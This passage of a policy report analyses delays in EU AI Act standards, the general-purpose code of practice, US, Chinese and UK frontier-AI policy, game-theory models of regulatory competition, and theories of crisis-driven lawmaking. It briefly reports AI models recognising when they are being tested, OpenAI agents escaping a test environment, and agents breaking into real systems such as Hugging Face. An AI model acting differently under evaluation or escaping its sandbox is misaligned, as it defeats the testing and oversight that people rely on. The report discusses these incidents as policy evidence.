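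Another cause is that, as Smith writes, the Commission asked for standards in areas with no established practice to write down. The order in which the drafts advanced supports this explanation. The draft on quality management, which is largely about procedures, advanced first. The standards on bias and datasets depend on agreed measurements, and in December 2025 the committee was still waiting for working drafts of both.

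But novelty can't fully explain the delays, because European standards on familiar subjects are often late too. Smith's examples include the revision of the main cement standard, which has been under way for over a decade.

The experts also had heated debates over working methods, participation rules and governance, according to Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*. In 2024, JTC 21 declined to develop two key standards jointly with the international bodies ISO and IEC, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). This early decision probably slowed the work. Joint development might have let the committee reuse more international text, but would have given it less control over the content.

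The decision looks defensible given the Commission's assessment of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that was available from 2023. The Commission concluded that the standard couldn't satisfy the Act's article on quality management, partly because "risk" means different things in the two texts. The European draft on risk management explicitly excludes risks to the organisation itself, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management*. A bank's management might reasonably treat a lawsuit as the main risk of a biased lending model, whereas the Act covers the risk to people who are refused loans.

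An average European standard takes six years, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), so EN 18286 was quick, even though it was late. The April 2025 deadline allowed less than a third of the usual time for an unusually hard subject. Scale, inexperience and quarrels slowed the work, but even a well-run committee would probably have missed that deadline. The legislators then based the Act's timetable on the assumption that the standards would be ready.

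### Who writes the standards

JTC 21's members come from large and small companies, universities, public authorities, unions and consumer groups. Outsiders can't check the balance between these groups, because the committee's online platform records which national organisation appointed each expert but not who employs them, and its working documents are confidential.

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work. It argued that the Commission should publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes, because the EU's highest court treats harmonised standards as part of EU law and ruled in 2024 that the public must have access to them. In February 2026 the Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the ruling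 doesn't cover drafts and minutes.

The Commission also cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. This is weak evidence of balance. "Independents" could include consultants with corporate clients, which is why the complainant wanted consultants to name their clients. Counting experts also doesn't show who writes the text. A large company can pay an engineer to attend meetings for years, while the European Trade Union Confederation receives about €366,000 a year from the EU for all its standards work.

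But some corporate presence is unavoidable. The complainant wanted rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that such a rule would exclude every company that makes AI systems, along with much of the expertise the committee was already short of.

In April 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that important questions about transparency remained. In her decision of November 25, summarised in the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission reviews the standards properly before approving them, but urged it to press the standards bodies for more openness.

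The secrecy makes regulatory capture hard to detect, because outsiders can't see what the largest companies ask for. Yet the committee's choices include discretionary decisions about how AI systems should protect people's fundamental rights, as the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* points out.

### The Digital Omnibus

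The EU eventually amended the AI Act because the standards were missing. The amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the first duties for high-risk systems would have applied.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
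| Fines for providers of those models | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on "nudification" apps | None | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk systems in uses such as hiring and policing | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

One explanation for the new dates is that companies couldn't reasonably comply without standards. According to the European Parliament, the Omnibus gives the delay in the standards as a reason. The other explanation is that businesses and some governments wanted lighter rules, mainly because they feared Europe was becoming uncompetitive, and used the late standards as an excuse.

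The case of general-purpose models helps to separate the effect of lobbying from that of missing standards. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on both the AI Act's high-risk duties and its duties on general-purpose models. The Commission refused. The duties on general-purpose models, which had detailed guidance by then, took effect the next month. In November the Commission proposed delaying only the high-risk duties, which still lacked standards.

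The length of the delay also fits the first explanation. The risk management draft was still collecting comments in November 2026, so the Commission is unlikely to cite a final version before well into 2027. That would leave companies a few months to adapt before December. The Commission had wanted the duties to start once the standards and other support were ready, with the dates in the table as the latest possible start. The final law made those dates the fixed start dates, which gave companies certainty but removed any chance of an earlier start.

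Still, the late standards did not force the EU to delay the duties. In *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*, a Commission spokesperson told Kroet that the standards "are not mandatory" and that companies could develop high-risk systems without them. The EU could have let the duties begin and accepted a messy first year, but the campaign probably made it less willing to do so. The campaign also explains the parts of the Omnibus unrelated to standards, such as simpler rules and more room for testing in real conditions.

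Some who wanted lighter duties were dissatisfied. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems and calls the Omnibus's changes "more cosmetic than real" because the EU had only bought time. If that is right, the campaign for lighter duties gained little more than the delay that the missing standards would have caused anyway.

The JTC 21 case shows how missing standards can stall a law, but they didn't delay the EU's rules on frontier safety. The high-risk duties cover particular uses of AI, while the chapter on general-purpose models covers the catastrophic risks of the most capable models.

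### The code of practice

For general-purpose models, the AI Act allows providers to rely on a code of practice until harmonised standards exist. The Commission's AI Office opened the drafting on September 30, 2024, with nearly a thousand participants. Independent experts chaired four working groups, and Yoshua Bengio led the one on technical ways to reduce risk. The experts published three drafts, took written comments on each, and finished the code on July 10, 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline.

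The code's safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. A company that signs it agrees to write a safety framework and to assess each model for four risks: loss of control, harmful manipulation, help with cyberattacks, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Before releasing a model, the company must report the results to the AI Office. It must also let qualified outside evaluators test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no suitable evaluator is available. Because it requires outside testing, the code comes close to a strong rule by the standard used for the American laws, though a company could rely heavily on those two exceptions.

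Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no large Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

In the first year that the duties applied, the AI Office could advise companies but not fine them. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, require changes, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in revenue could face a fine of $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Fines are for breaking the Act rather than the code, but for companies that signed the code, the Commission mainly checks whether they follow it. Meta, which has not signed, has to show in another way that it complies with the Act, and can expect more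 questions. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

The code took a little over nine months, compared with 41 months for the first harmonised standard. One reason is that the chairs could decide on the wording after hearing the comments, without a consensus or a vote of national organisations. The code also concerned only a few dozen companies, whereas the high-risk standards have to work for hospitals, banks and police forces.

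The code lacks the presumption of conformity, which the European Commission describes as unique to harmonised standards. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. Corporate Europe Observatory also made a familiar complaint about the fast drafting, arguing in 2025 that the large developers had better access to the drafters than other participants did.

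### Standards in the United States and at ISO

By July 2026, the international AI committee of ISO and IEC had published 44 standards and was working on 48 more, while JTC 21 had published 18 documents, several of them only reports. But much of the international committee's work deals with vocabulary, data quality and management. None of the major standards on Luxembourg's list is specifically about weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The closest are unfinished documents on the risks of generative AI and on what AI incident reports should contain.

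The leading US document is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in January 2023 after about a year and a half of consultation. NIST addressed frontier safety more directly in draft guidelines on preventing the misuse of powerful models, which it published in July 2024 and revised in January 2025.

In the United States, following a technical standard doesn't usually create a legal presumption of compliance, though a statute can provide one. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, gave some protection in court to companies that followed NIST's framework. California's and New York's frontier AI laws require developers only to explain how they use standards.

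NIST, like the code's chairs, was probably quicker than JTC 21 because one body made the final decisions and the result was not binding. Europe's standards take longer partly because they have more legal weight, which gives everyone involved a reason to dispute each clause.

### Standards for what nobody can yet measure

Bisconti and Galisai write that standardisation assumes stable methods that give consistent results when independent people apply them. AI doesn't fit this assumption well because a model can respond differently to the same input, updates change its behaviour, and small changes in the test data can cause large drops in performance.

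Some of this is sampling error. Suppose a standard required a model to succeed in fewer than 10% of attempts at some dangerous task, and the model's true success rate was 8%. A laboratory that ran 50 attempts would wrongly fail the model about 37% of the time, because it would see five or more successes. With 1,000 attempts, that would drop to about 1%. Bisconti and Galisai recommend that standards define reproducibility as stable measurements rather than identical outputs, and that laboratories report confidence intervals. These changes would largely solve the problem of sampling error.

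More attempts don't help when laboratories set up the test differently. Suppose a second laboratory gives the same model better instructions and a few software tools, and the model's success rate rises to 25%. Both laboratories' results are correct, but they measure what the model can do with different amounts of help. A standard would have to specify how hard testers must try to draw out a model's abilities, and the best techniques for doing this change every few months.

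Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell tests from real use much better than chance, though less well than people. Some dangers also can't be tested directly. For example, testers can't let a novice make a real pathogen, so they use quizzes and harmless laboratory tasks, and experts disagree about how well these predict whether a novice could make one.

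Even a perfect measurement of risk would not settle how much risk is acceptable. Standards bodies typically avoid hard questions of value, according to *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, and JTC 21 has done so here. According to DIN's summary of the risk management draft, providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". SB 53 gives frontier developers much the same freedom. A company could therefore follow the standard and still accept a risk that most people would reject.

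Bisconti and Galisai think general standards can't set such levels, because an error rate that is fine for moderating online comments would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They would add separate thresholds for each sector. According to *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), the Commission's research centre prefers a small number of requirements for all sectors, with sector-specific ones only where strictly necessary. Frontier safety is easier in this one respect, because a standard would need thresholds for a few catastrophic harms that are about equally unacceptable in every sector.

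Standards bodies could standardise parts of frontier safety now, without agreement on how dangerous a model is. Engineers already know a good deal about protecting valuable files, keeping tamper-proof logs and isolating a test computer from the internet. An isolation standard would have been relevant in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment. Standards could also specify what a developer must disclose about each test, such as the number of attempts and the tools the model had.

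A harmonised standard for dangerous capabilities would be premature, and might be worse than none. If the Official Journal cited a standard with a weak test, a developer whose model passed it would gain the presumption of conformity, and the AI Office would have to prove that the model was unsafe. While methods for measuring these capabilities are this unsettled, the public is better off with a code that gives no such presumption, even if companies would like more certainty.

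### Ways to shorten the wait

If the standards bodies fail to deliver, Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write the requirements itself as "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, but might reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. Common specifications would remove the need to find consensus, but experts would still be in short supply. The Commission's review of the drafts in 2025 took about a dozen officials, and writing the standards would take many more.

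Small drafting groups are a more modest change, with mixed results so far. The October 2025 measures were supposed to deliver the standards by the end of 2026. Most of the standards will miss that date too, though they may have been even later without the measures. Objections from the wider committee also count for less, and a company might have to follow a standard with known faults until the next edition corrects them.

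The Commission now assesses each draft before the public enquiry instead of waiting for the finished standard, a less prominent change that may have helped more. When it reviewed the cybersecurity draft in 2025, it decided that the text couldn't support a presumption of conformity, and the drafters began a thorough rewrite. Normally, they might not have learned this until after publication.

Interim codes have the best record on speed. They suit frontier AI because there are few developers and the content will need frequent revision. But a company can refuse to sign, as Meta did, so the codes work only if a binding law backs them with a credible fine. The United States has no federal frontier law, so a similar American code would be another voluntary promise.

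In October 2026 the Commission proposed reforms to standard-setting as a whole. They would set clearer deadlines, clarify when common specifications are allowed, let companies use interim documents to show compliance, and bring in other standards organisations for urgent or specialised subjects. If the Parliament and the Council agree, the Commission expects the average time for a standard to fall from six years to four. At that pace, a standard for frontier models requested in January 2027 would be ready in January 2031. By contrast, Ball expects an expensive AI capability to become ten times cheaper in about a year.

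## Fear of falling behind other countries

The EU can write one law for 27 countries, but a government that acts alone has to worry about all the developers its law doesn't reach. According to the competition argument, such a government imposes costs on its own companies that foreign companies avoid. Its country loses investment, jobs and perhaps a military advantage, and gains little safety, because a pathogen designed with a foreign model spreads just as easily.

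The argument combines two independent claims, that safety laws are costly and that they are futile. An audit that cost almost nothing would still be futile if the dangerous model came from abroad, and an expensive one could be worthwhile if it made the most dangerous developer safe. In American politics, the feared rival is nearly always China. Ministers' explanations show that the fear in Britain is more about losing access to American models.

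### Two ways to model the problem

Suppose countries A and B each decide whether to regulate their AI developers. A country that regulates loses 1 point. If only one country regulates, the other pulls ahead and gains 3 points, while the regulated country loses another 3. An unregulated industry in either country also endangers both. In the first table, each unregulated industry does 2 points of expected damage to each country.

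| | B regulates | B stays unregulated |
|---|---|---|
| A regulates | A −1, B −1 | A −6, B +1 |
| A stays unregulated | A +1, B −6 | A −4, B −4 |

Country A does better without rules whatever country B does. If B regulates, A gets 1 without rules instead of −1 with them, and if B doesn't, A gets −4 instead of −6. The same is true for B, so neither regulates and both get −4, although both would get −1 if they both regulated. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Even if B promised to regulate and A believed it, A would still choose not to.

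Suppose one unregulated industry is enough to cause most of the danger, perhaps because a model that escapes human control is a disaster wherever it was built. The first unregulated industry does 6 points of damage to both countries, and a second adds only 2 more.

| | B regulates | B stays unregulated |
|---|---|---|
| A regulates | A −1, B −1 | A −10, B −3 |
| A stays unregulated | A −3, B −10 | A −8, B −8 |

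A now does best by matching B. If B regulates, A gets −1 by regulating and −3 by not regulating. If B doesn't regulate, A gets −10 by regulating and −8 by not regulating. This is an assurance game, in which each country would regulate if it were sure the other would too. With these numbers, A should regulate if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do so.

More generally, let L be the value of a lead, c the cost of regulating, D₁ the damage from one unregulated industry and D₂ the damage from two. A country whose rival regulates should do the same if:

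D₁ > L + c

A country whose rival does not regulate should still do so if:

D₂ − D₁ > L + c

If only the first condition holds, the countries are in an assurance game. If neither holds, but both countries would still be better off with rules than without, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the second holds, a country gains from regulating even if the other does not. Two people can therefore accept the same model but disagree about policy if one sees frontier AI mainly as a strategic asset (a large L) and the other fears losing control of it (a large D₁).

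The best evidence about which game applies would be how a government responds once it is confident that its rival has accepted similar rules. It would adopt them too in an assurance game, but take advantage of the rival's restraint in a prisoner's dilemma. Spending on verification is weaker evidence. Confirming that a rival complies can be enough in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma a country must also be able to punish cheating. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in October 2026 that the government would explore how British hardware expertise could help verify claims about AI development (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). That fits a belief that assurance is possible. The lack of a federal American statute fits the first table, but lobbying and the dispute over state laws could explain it equally well.

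### What China requires of its developers

Chinese AI developers have worked under binding rules since August 15, 2023, when the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect, although the competition argument often assumes they have none. A company must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion, which in practice covers most general chatbots. Technical requirements from February 2024 call for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

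These rules mostly protect the government's control over information. The first category of unacceptable answers covers content such as calls to overthrow the state. The Interim Measures also exempt models that a company does not offer to the Chinese public, so the company could use a dangerous model internally without registering it. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, discusses loss of control and help with weapons but is only guidance. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better monitoring of AI risks but gives frontier developers no specific duties.

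China's experience is good evidence that a compulsory check before release need not be ruinous. DeepSeek released R1 under China's rules in January 2025, and the model came close to the best American models of the time. China's experience is much weaker evidence about whether it would match an American law on catastrophic risk. The Chinese government had its own reasons for wanting to control what chatbots say, whatever other countries did, so its rules are weak evidence of which of the two games it thinks it is playing.

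### Do rules slow developers down or drive them away?

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the British research centre GovAI, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies released 11% of these later in the EU than in the United States, or not at all, and the figure for the UK was 7%. The researchers tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, chiefly data protection law. They found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act caused any, though its duties on general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period and the European Commission could not yet impose fines.

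Most of the affected models were not the best available. Britain never had to wait for the top model on the study's capability index. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, but European developers could build on the model as soon as American ones could.

These figures measure how long customers waited. They don't show that regulation slowed the developers, since a company can postpone a release in Europe without delaying its research in the United States. There is little direct evidence on whether regulation slows development. The American state laws probably have a small effect, because they mostly require what the leading companies already did. A strict audit could cause a longer delay. If a developer was three months ahead of its rivals and an audit added a month to each release, it would lose a third of its lead, unless the auditors could work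 while the company did its own testing.

Companies threaten to leave a country more often than they actually leave. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. OpenAI has since opened several offices there. Moving its headquarters wouldn't have helped much, because the Act covers any provider that puts a model on the EU market. Still, companies might choose countries with lenient rules, which is one reason *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) argues that national rules should overlap.

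The economists Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed the longer record of research on pollution rules in 2017. They found that countries with strict rules lost some trade, jobs and factories in the short run, but that these effects were small compared with other influences on where companies locate. AI may be different because a developer can rent computing power abroad more easily than a steelmaker can move a furnace, though the developer's researchers may be harder to move than either.

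### Do large markets export their rules?

Regulating alone is less futile if a large market's rules spread beyond its borders, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford called the "Brussels effect" in 2012. Companies sometimes follow EU rules everywhere because a separate product for Europe would cost more. This happens only when the market is too large to abandon and the product is hard to split into versions.

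Safety testing is hard to vary by country, because once a developer has tested a model's knowledge of biological weapons for the EU's code of practice, it has the results for every country. Release is much easier to vary, as the delays in GovAI's data show. The Brussels effect should therefore be stronger for testing than for a ban on releasing a dangerous model, which a company could obey in Europe and ignore elsewhere.

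CSIS found the same four duties in every American and international framework it compared: write a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. Rules spreading from one jurisdiction to another could explain the overlap, but legislators may instead have copied the companies, many of which had already promised these things in Seoul.

Market pressure is weakest for developers that give their models away. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) describes a scenario in which open-source developers gradually release models more responsibly to protect their reputations and market access, with Europe shaping their practices through trade. This could happen with a company that also sells cloud services in Europe, but a developer that earns nothing there has little to lose by ignoring European rules.

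### Europe's turn towards competitiveness

The EU has the market power to regulate first, but its leaders have become more worried that regulation puts European companies at a disadvantage. In a September 2024 report for the European Commission, Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, counted around 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He argued that this regulation held back young European companies while American and Chinese ones pulled ahead.

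In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI. That same week it said it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win damages. The Commission's stated reason was that the Parliament and national governments were unlikely to agree on it. Because liability is a strong form of regulation, withdrawing the directive was a bigger retreat than the delays in the Digital Omnibus.

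The United States also opposed foreign rules. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* reports that President Trump had called EU fines on technology companies "a form of taxation", and that Vice President JD Vance attacked "excessive regulation" at the Paris AI summit that February. Ten days after the summit, Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or rules burdened American companies.

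Such a threat raises c, the cost of regulating. In the second table, a tariff that lowered each regulating country's payoff by more than 2 points would turn the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, so a powerful country can make its allies' fears about competition come true.

American pressure probably isn't the main cause of Europe's turn, since Draghi's report came out before Trump won the election. The Commission also denied that it was cutting rules to please the United States, and it still refused to postpone the AI Act's duties on frontier developers that summer.

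### The bill Britain promised

Britain is a useful test of the competition argument because it lacks several of the American obstacles. Labour won a majority of more than 170 seats in July 2024. No president could veto its bills, and it faced no dispute over state laws.

The King's Speech that month, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, said that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models (Deniston, Edwards and Bond, *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*). This wording committed ministers to less than promising a particular bill would have.

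The UK government's planned bill would have required companies to submit large language models to the AI Safety Institute for testing, according to City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays*. Ministers had expected to publish it before Christmas 2024 but delayed it until at least summer 2025. They were wary of discouraging investment, particularly by American technology companies, and anonymous Labour sources said ministers also wanted to please the Trump administration.

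By June 2025 ministers were planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which musicians and AI companies were already fighting over. The broader bill would have to wait for another session of Parliament. That November a minister told the House of Lords that she "cannot confirm the timing of any such Bill", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). The next King's Speech, in May 2026, did not include it, as IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026) noted.

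Andy Burnham then replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, and AI agents began breaking into real systems. In August Narayan defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out a law, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). By October he was saying he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports an unusual argument from the minister, Narayan, that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He said the country lacks the data centres to build it and that copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, replied that Narayan was "overstating the position". Developers can train on licensed material, and those that copy without permission mainly risk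 a lawsuit from the owners. But if Narayan were right, Britain would have no frontier training to lose, and the fear of driving it abroad would be groundless.

On December 6, 2026, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, raised a different fear, telling the BBC that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it legislated (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’*). He thought that making independent tests compulsory would be counterproductive and that no single country could pass such a law. He said that proposing rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. He added that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

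The evidence for Reynolds's fear is thin. British data protection law applied throughout the period that GovAI studied, and companies never held back the leading model. Britain did risk losing important models in June 2026, when it had no frontier law, because American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw both Mythos and Fable. GovAI concludes that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. But a compulsory test before release would demand more of companies than data protection law does, so their past behaviour doesn't settle how they would respond to one.

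The competition argument also can't explain the whole delay. Adding copyright to the bill made it harder to pass for domestic reasons, and Labour changed its leader before returning to the subject. But the reasons ministers and their colleagues gave repeatedly involved American companies and the American government.

### A strong institute with no powers

In the October 2026 speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in mills achieved little until 1833, when the country appointed its first four factory inspectors. He concluded that laws need institutions with the expertise to act. Britain has the opposite problem with frontier AI, because its AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) has more than a hundred specialists but no law for them to enforce.

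Constantin reports that two OpenAI tools broke the institute's hardest hacking test in five hours. The institute can warn the company and ministers about serious findings like this, but it can't require a fix or delay a release.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of MPs, wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, that a company will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute and the company disagree about safety. The committee listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of powers to obtain access to models, verify companies' safety claims and halt a release. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, an independent think tank, had already warned that the government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis, according to Burges Salmon's *Preparing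 for AI emergencies*.

Companies voluntarily show the institute their models early, and Constantin, citing a Guardian report, notes that officials fear a new regulator would end this goodwill. That fear is more plausible than the fear that companies would stop selling in Britain, because a company would lose customers by leaving the market but would lose very little if it stopped inviting testers.

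Access that depends on goodwill can also be lost. Narayan told Parliament in October that the government had spent several weeks working with the companies and the US government to keep the institute's access. A statute could make testing a condition of selling in Britain, but it couldn't stop the US government from forbidding American companies to share an unreleased model.

The government's amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is hard to reconcile with what Reynolds said. Elle Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that the amendment would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. It could apply to a developer whose model an energy company or data centre relied on. Smith opposes the amendment and cites GovAI's 7% figure to suggest that it might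 cause delays. The figure is weak evidence for this, because GovAI traced most of the delays to data protection, which the amendment doesn't concern.

If Smith's reading is right, Britain could get a fairly strong but narrow rule through a bill about something else. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government tabled the amendment on October 19, and that it would need consultation and secondary legislation before it had much effect. The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on November 24, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). On November 30, the government was still promising to pass it.

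### Who can act alone

Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain. More generally, a jurisdiction can regulate AI without the rest of the world's agreement if it hosts either the developers or enough of their customers.

A government has the most power over AI developers based in its own country, because its inspectors can enter their laboratories and its courts can stop a training run. The United States is in the strongest position, since a federal law would cover most frontier development and so remove much of the danger by itself. California has shown that even a state can impose duties on these companies without them leaving. A host government's power shrinks as falling costs let foreign developers catch up.

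A country's customers give it leverage over an AI company only if the company would rather comply than leave. The British economy is about a fifth the size of the EU's, so a company would give up much less by leaving Britain. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) also note Britain's limited leverage, but they recommend a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI. The two positions are compatible because even a small market can probably demand things that are easy to provide, such as incident reports, especially if companies already provide them to California or the EU.

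A condition of sale also misses dangers that arise without a sale. Anyone can download an open model, and the MPs' committee warned that Chinese developers are releasing more of them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, so a rule that applied from the time a customer bought the model would have taken effect too late.

For dangers like these, Britain needs other governments to cooperate. Burnham wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact", under which developers would report incidents quickly and let independent experts check how they manage risks, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The United States and China both belong to the G20, so it is a sensible place to seek assurances from them. But within a week of Burnham announcing the plan on November 30, his business secretary rejected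 compulsory independent tests in Britain. Other governments could reasonably ask why they should act before Britain does.

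## Whether a crisis removes the obstacles

None of political science's three well-known theories of sudden policy change implies that a crisis is enough. A scare ought still to weaken several of the obstacles to AI safety laws at once, because voters start paying attention, companies find it harder to call the danger imaginary, and party leaders find time for a vote. The alarming incidents of 2026 should therefore have made strong AI laws much easier to pass.

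### Three theories of sudden change

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied "focusing events". These are sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or show that greater harm is possible, affect a particular place or group, and become known to officials and the public at about the same time. Because everyone finds out together, nobody has time to prepare a reassuring account. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that a disaster changed the debate most where organised groups were ready to use it. After an oil spill, for example, environmental groups could blame the oil company, whereas few groups campaign on earthquakes.

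One of those oil spills ended a dispute much like the one over state AI laws. For about fourteen years, Congress had failed to pass a general law on liability for spills, largely because members disagreed over whether it should override stricter state laws. In March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. The Oil Pollution Act, which became law in August 1990, allowed states to have stricter laws.

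John Kingdon put less weight on the event itself. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three "streams" that mostly run separately: problems people worry about, proposals specialists have worked out, and politics, such as elections and the public mood. A law can pass when the three come together in a "policy window", usually because a persistent advocate connects them. Windows close quickly because attention fades, sympathetic officials leave, or people feel they have dealt with the problem.

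Suppose the public cares about a problem 20% of the time, a suitable draft bill exists 50% of the time, and the people with vetoes are willing to let it pass 25% of the time. If these are independent, all three coincide 2.5% of the time. A crisis that guarantees public attention raises the chance only to 12.5%. If a draft is also ready, the chance is 25%, and the only remaining obstacle is the people with vetoes. A crisis may make them more willing too, so the example probably understates its effect.

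In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found that policy on a subject often hardly changes for decades and then changes a great deal within a few years. They called this punctuated equilibrium, after a theory in evolutionary biology. In the quiet periods, a small group of officials, committee members and companies controls policy, helped by the subject's favorable public image. In the 1950s, for example, people associated nuclear power with cheap electricity. Once they associated it with accidents and waste, opponents took their case to courts, state governments and other committees, and the group lost control.

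In a simple version of their theory, pressure for a law rises by one point a year, and Congress acts only when it reaches ten. A scare that adds three points would lead to a new law in year seven but not in year five, so two similar scares can have very different results.

Birkland explains why attention jumps, Kingdon explains what else has to be in place, and Baumgartner and Jones explain why years of inaction can end abruptly. Applying their theories to AI would mean examining how visible and harmful the incidents were (Birkland), whether there was a good draft and a willing president (Kingdon), and whether AI policy had spread beyond the small group that usually handles it (Baumgartner and Jones). All three theories are also compatible with a scare that produces no law, so they explain the past better than they predict what Congress will do.

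### Thalidomide, Chernobyl and the ozone layer

Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in December 1959 and introduced a bill in 1961 to lower prices and require proof that drugs worked. By June 1962 his opponents in the Senate had removed much of the bill, with help from the Kennedy administration. On July 15, the *Washington Post* reported how Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had kept thalidomide off the American market. The sedative had caused severe birth defects in around 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. President Kennedy signed a strengthened bill on October 10, less than three months after the article. No member of either chamber had voted against it.

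Thalidomide is the standard case of a crisis rescuing a bill, but most of the bill didn't address the danger thalidomide had exposed. Kelsey had blocked the drug under a 1938 law that already required companies to show that a drug was safe. The main new requirement in 1962 was to prove that a drug worked, and thalidomide did work as a sedative. Some clauses responded to the scandal more directly, such as a requirement for patients' consent in drug trials, but Congress largely passed what Kefauver had already prepared. His plan to lower prices by limiting patents, which had little to do with birth defects, didn't pass.

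The Chernobyl reactor exploded on April 26, 1986, and about thirty people died within months. The Soviet government said nothing in public for two days, until workers at a Swedish power plant detected the fallout. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted two treaties, one on notifying other countries of a nuclear accident and one on helping countries respond to one. The drafters could work quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on both subjects shortly before the accident.

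Rules on running reactors safely took much longer. Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety only in 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing each other's reports rather than on penalties. The EU had no binding directive on the safety of nuclear plants until 2009. A duty to report accidents was easier to agree on because it required little of governments and a draft already existed, while strict safety rules would have let foreigners interfere with national power stations. So even the worst nuclear accident in history led to mostly weak international rules, by the standard this report uses for AI.

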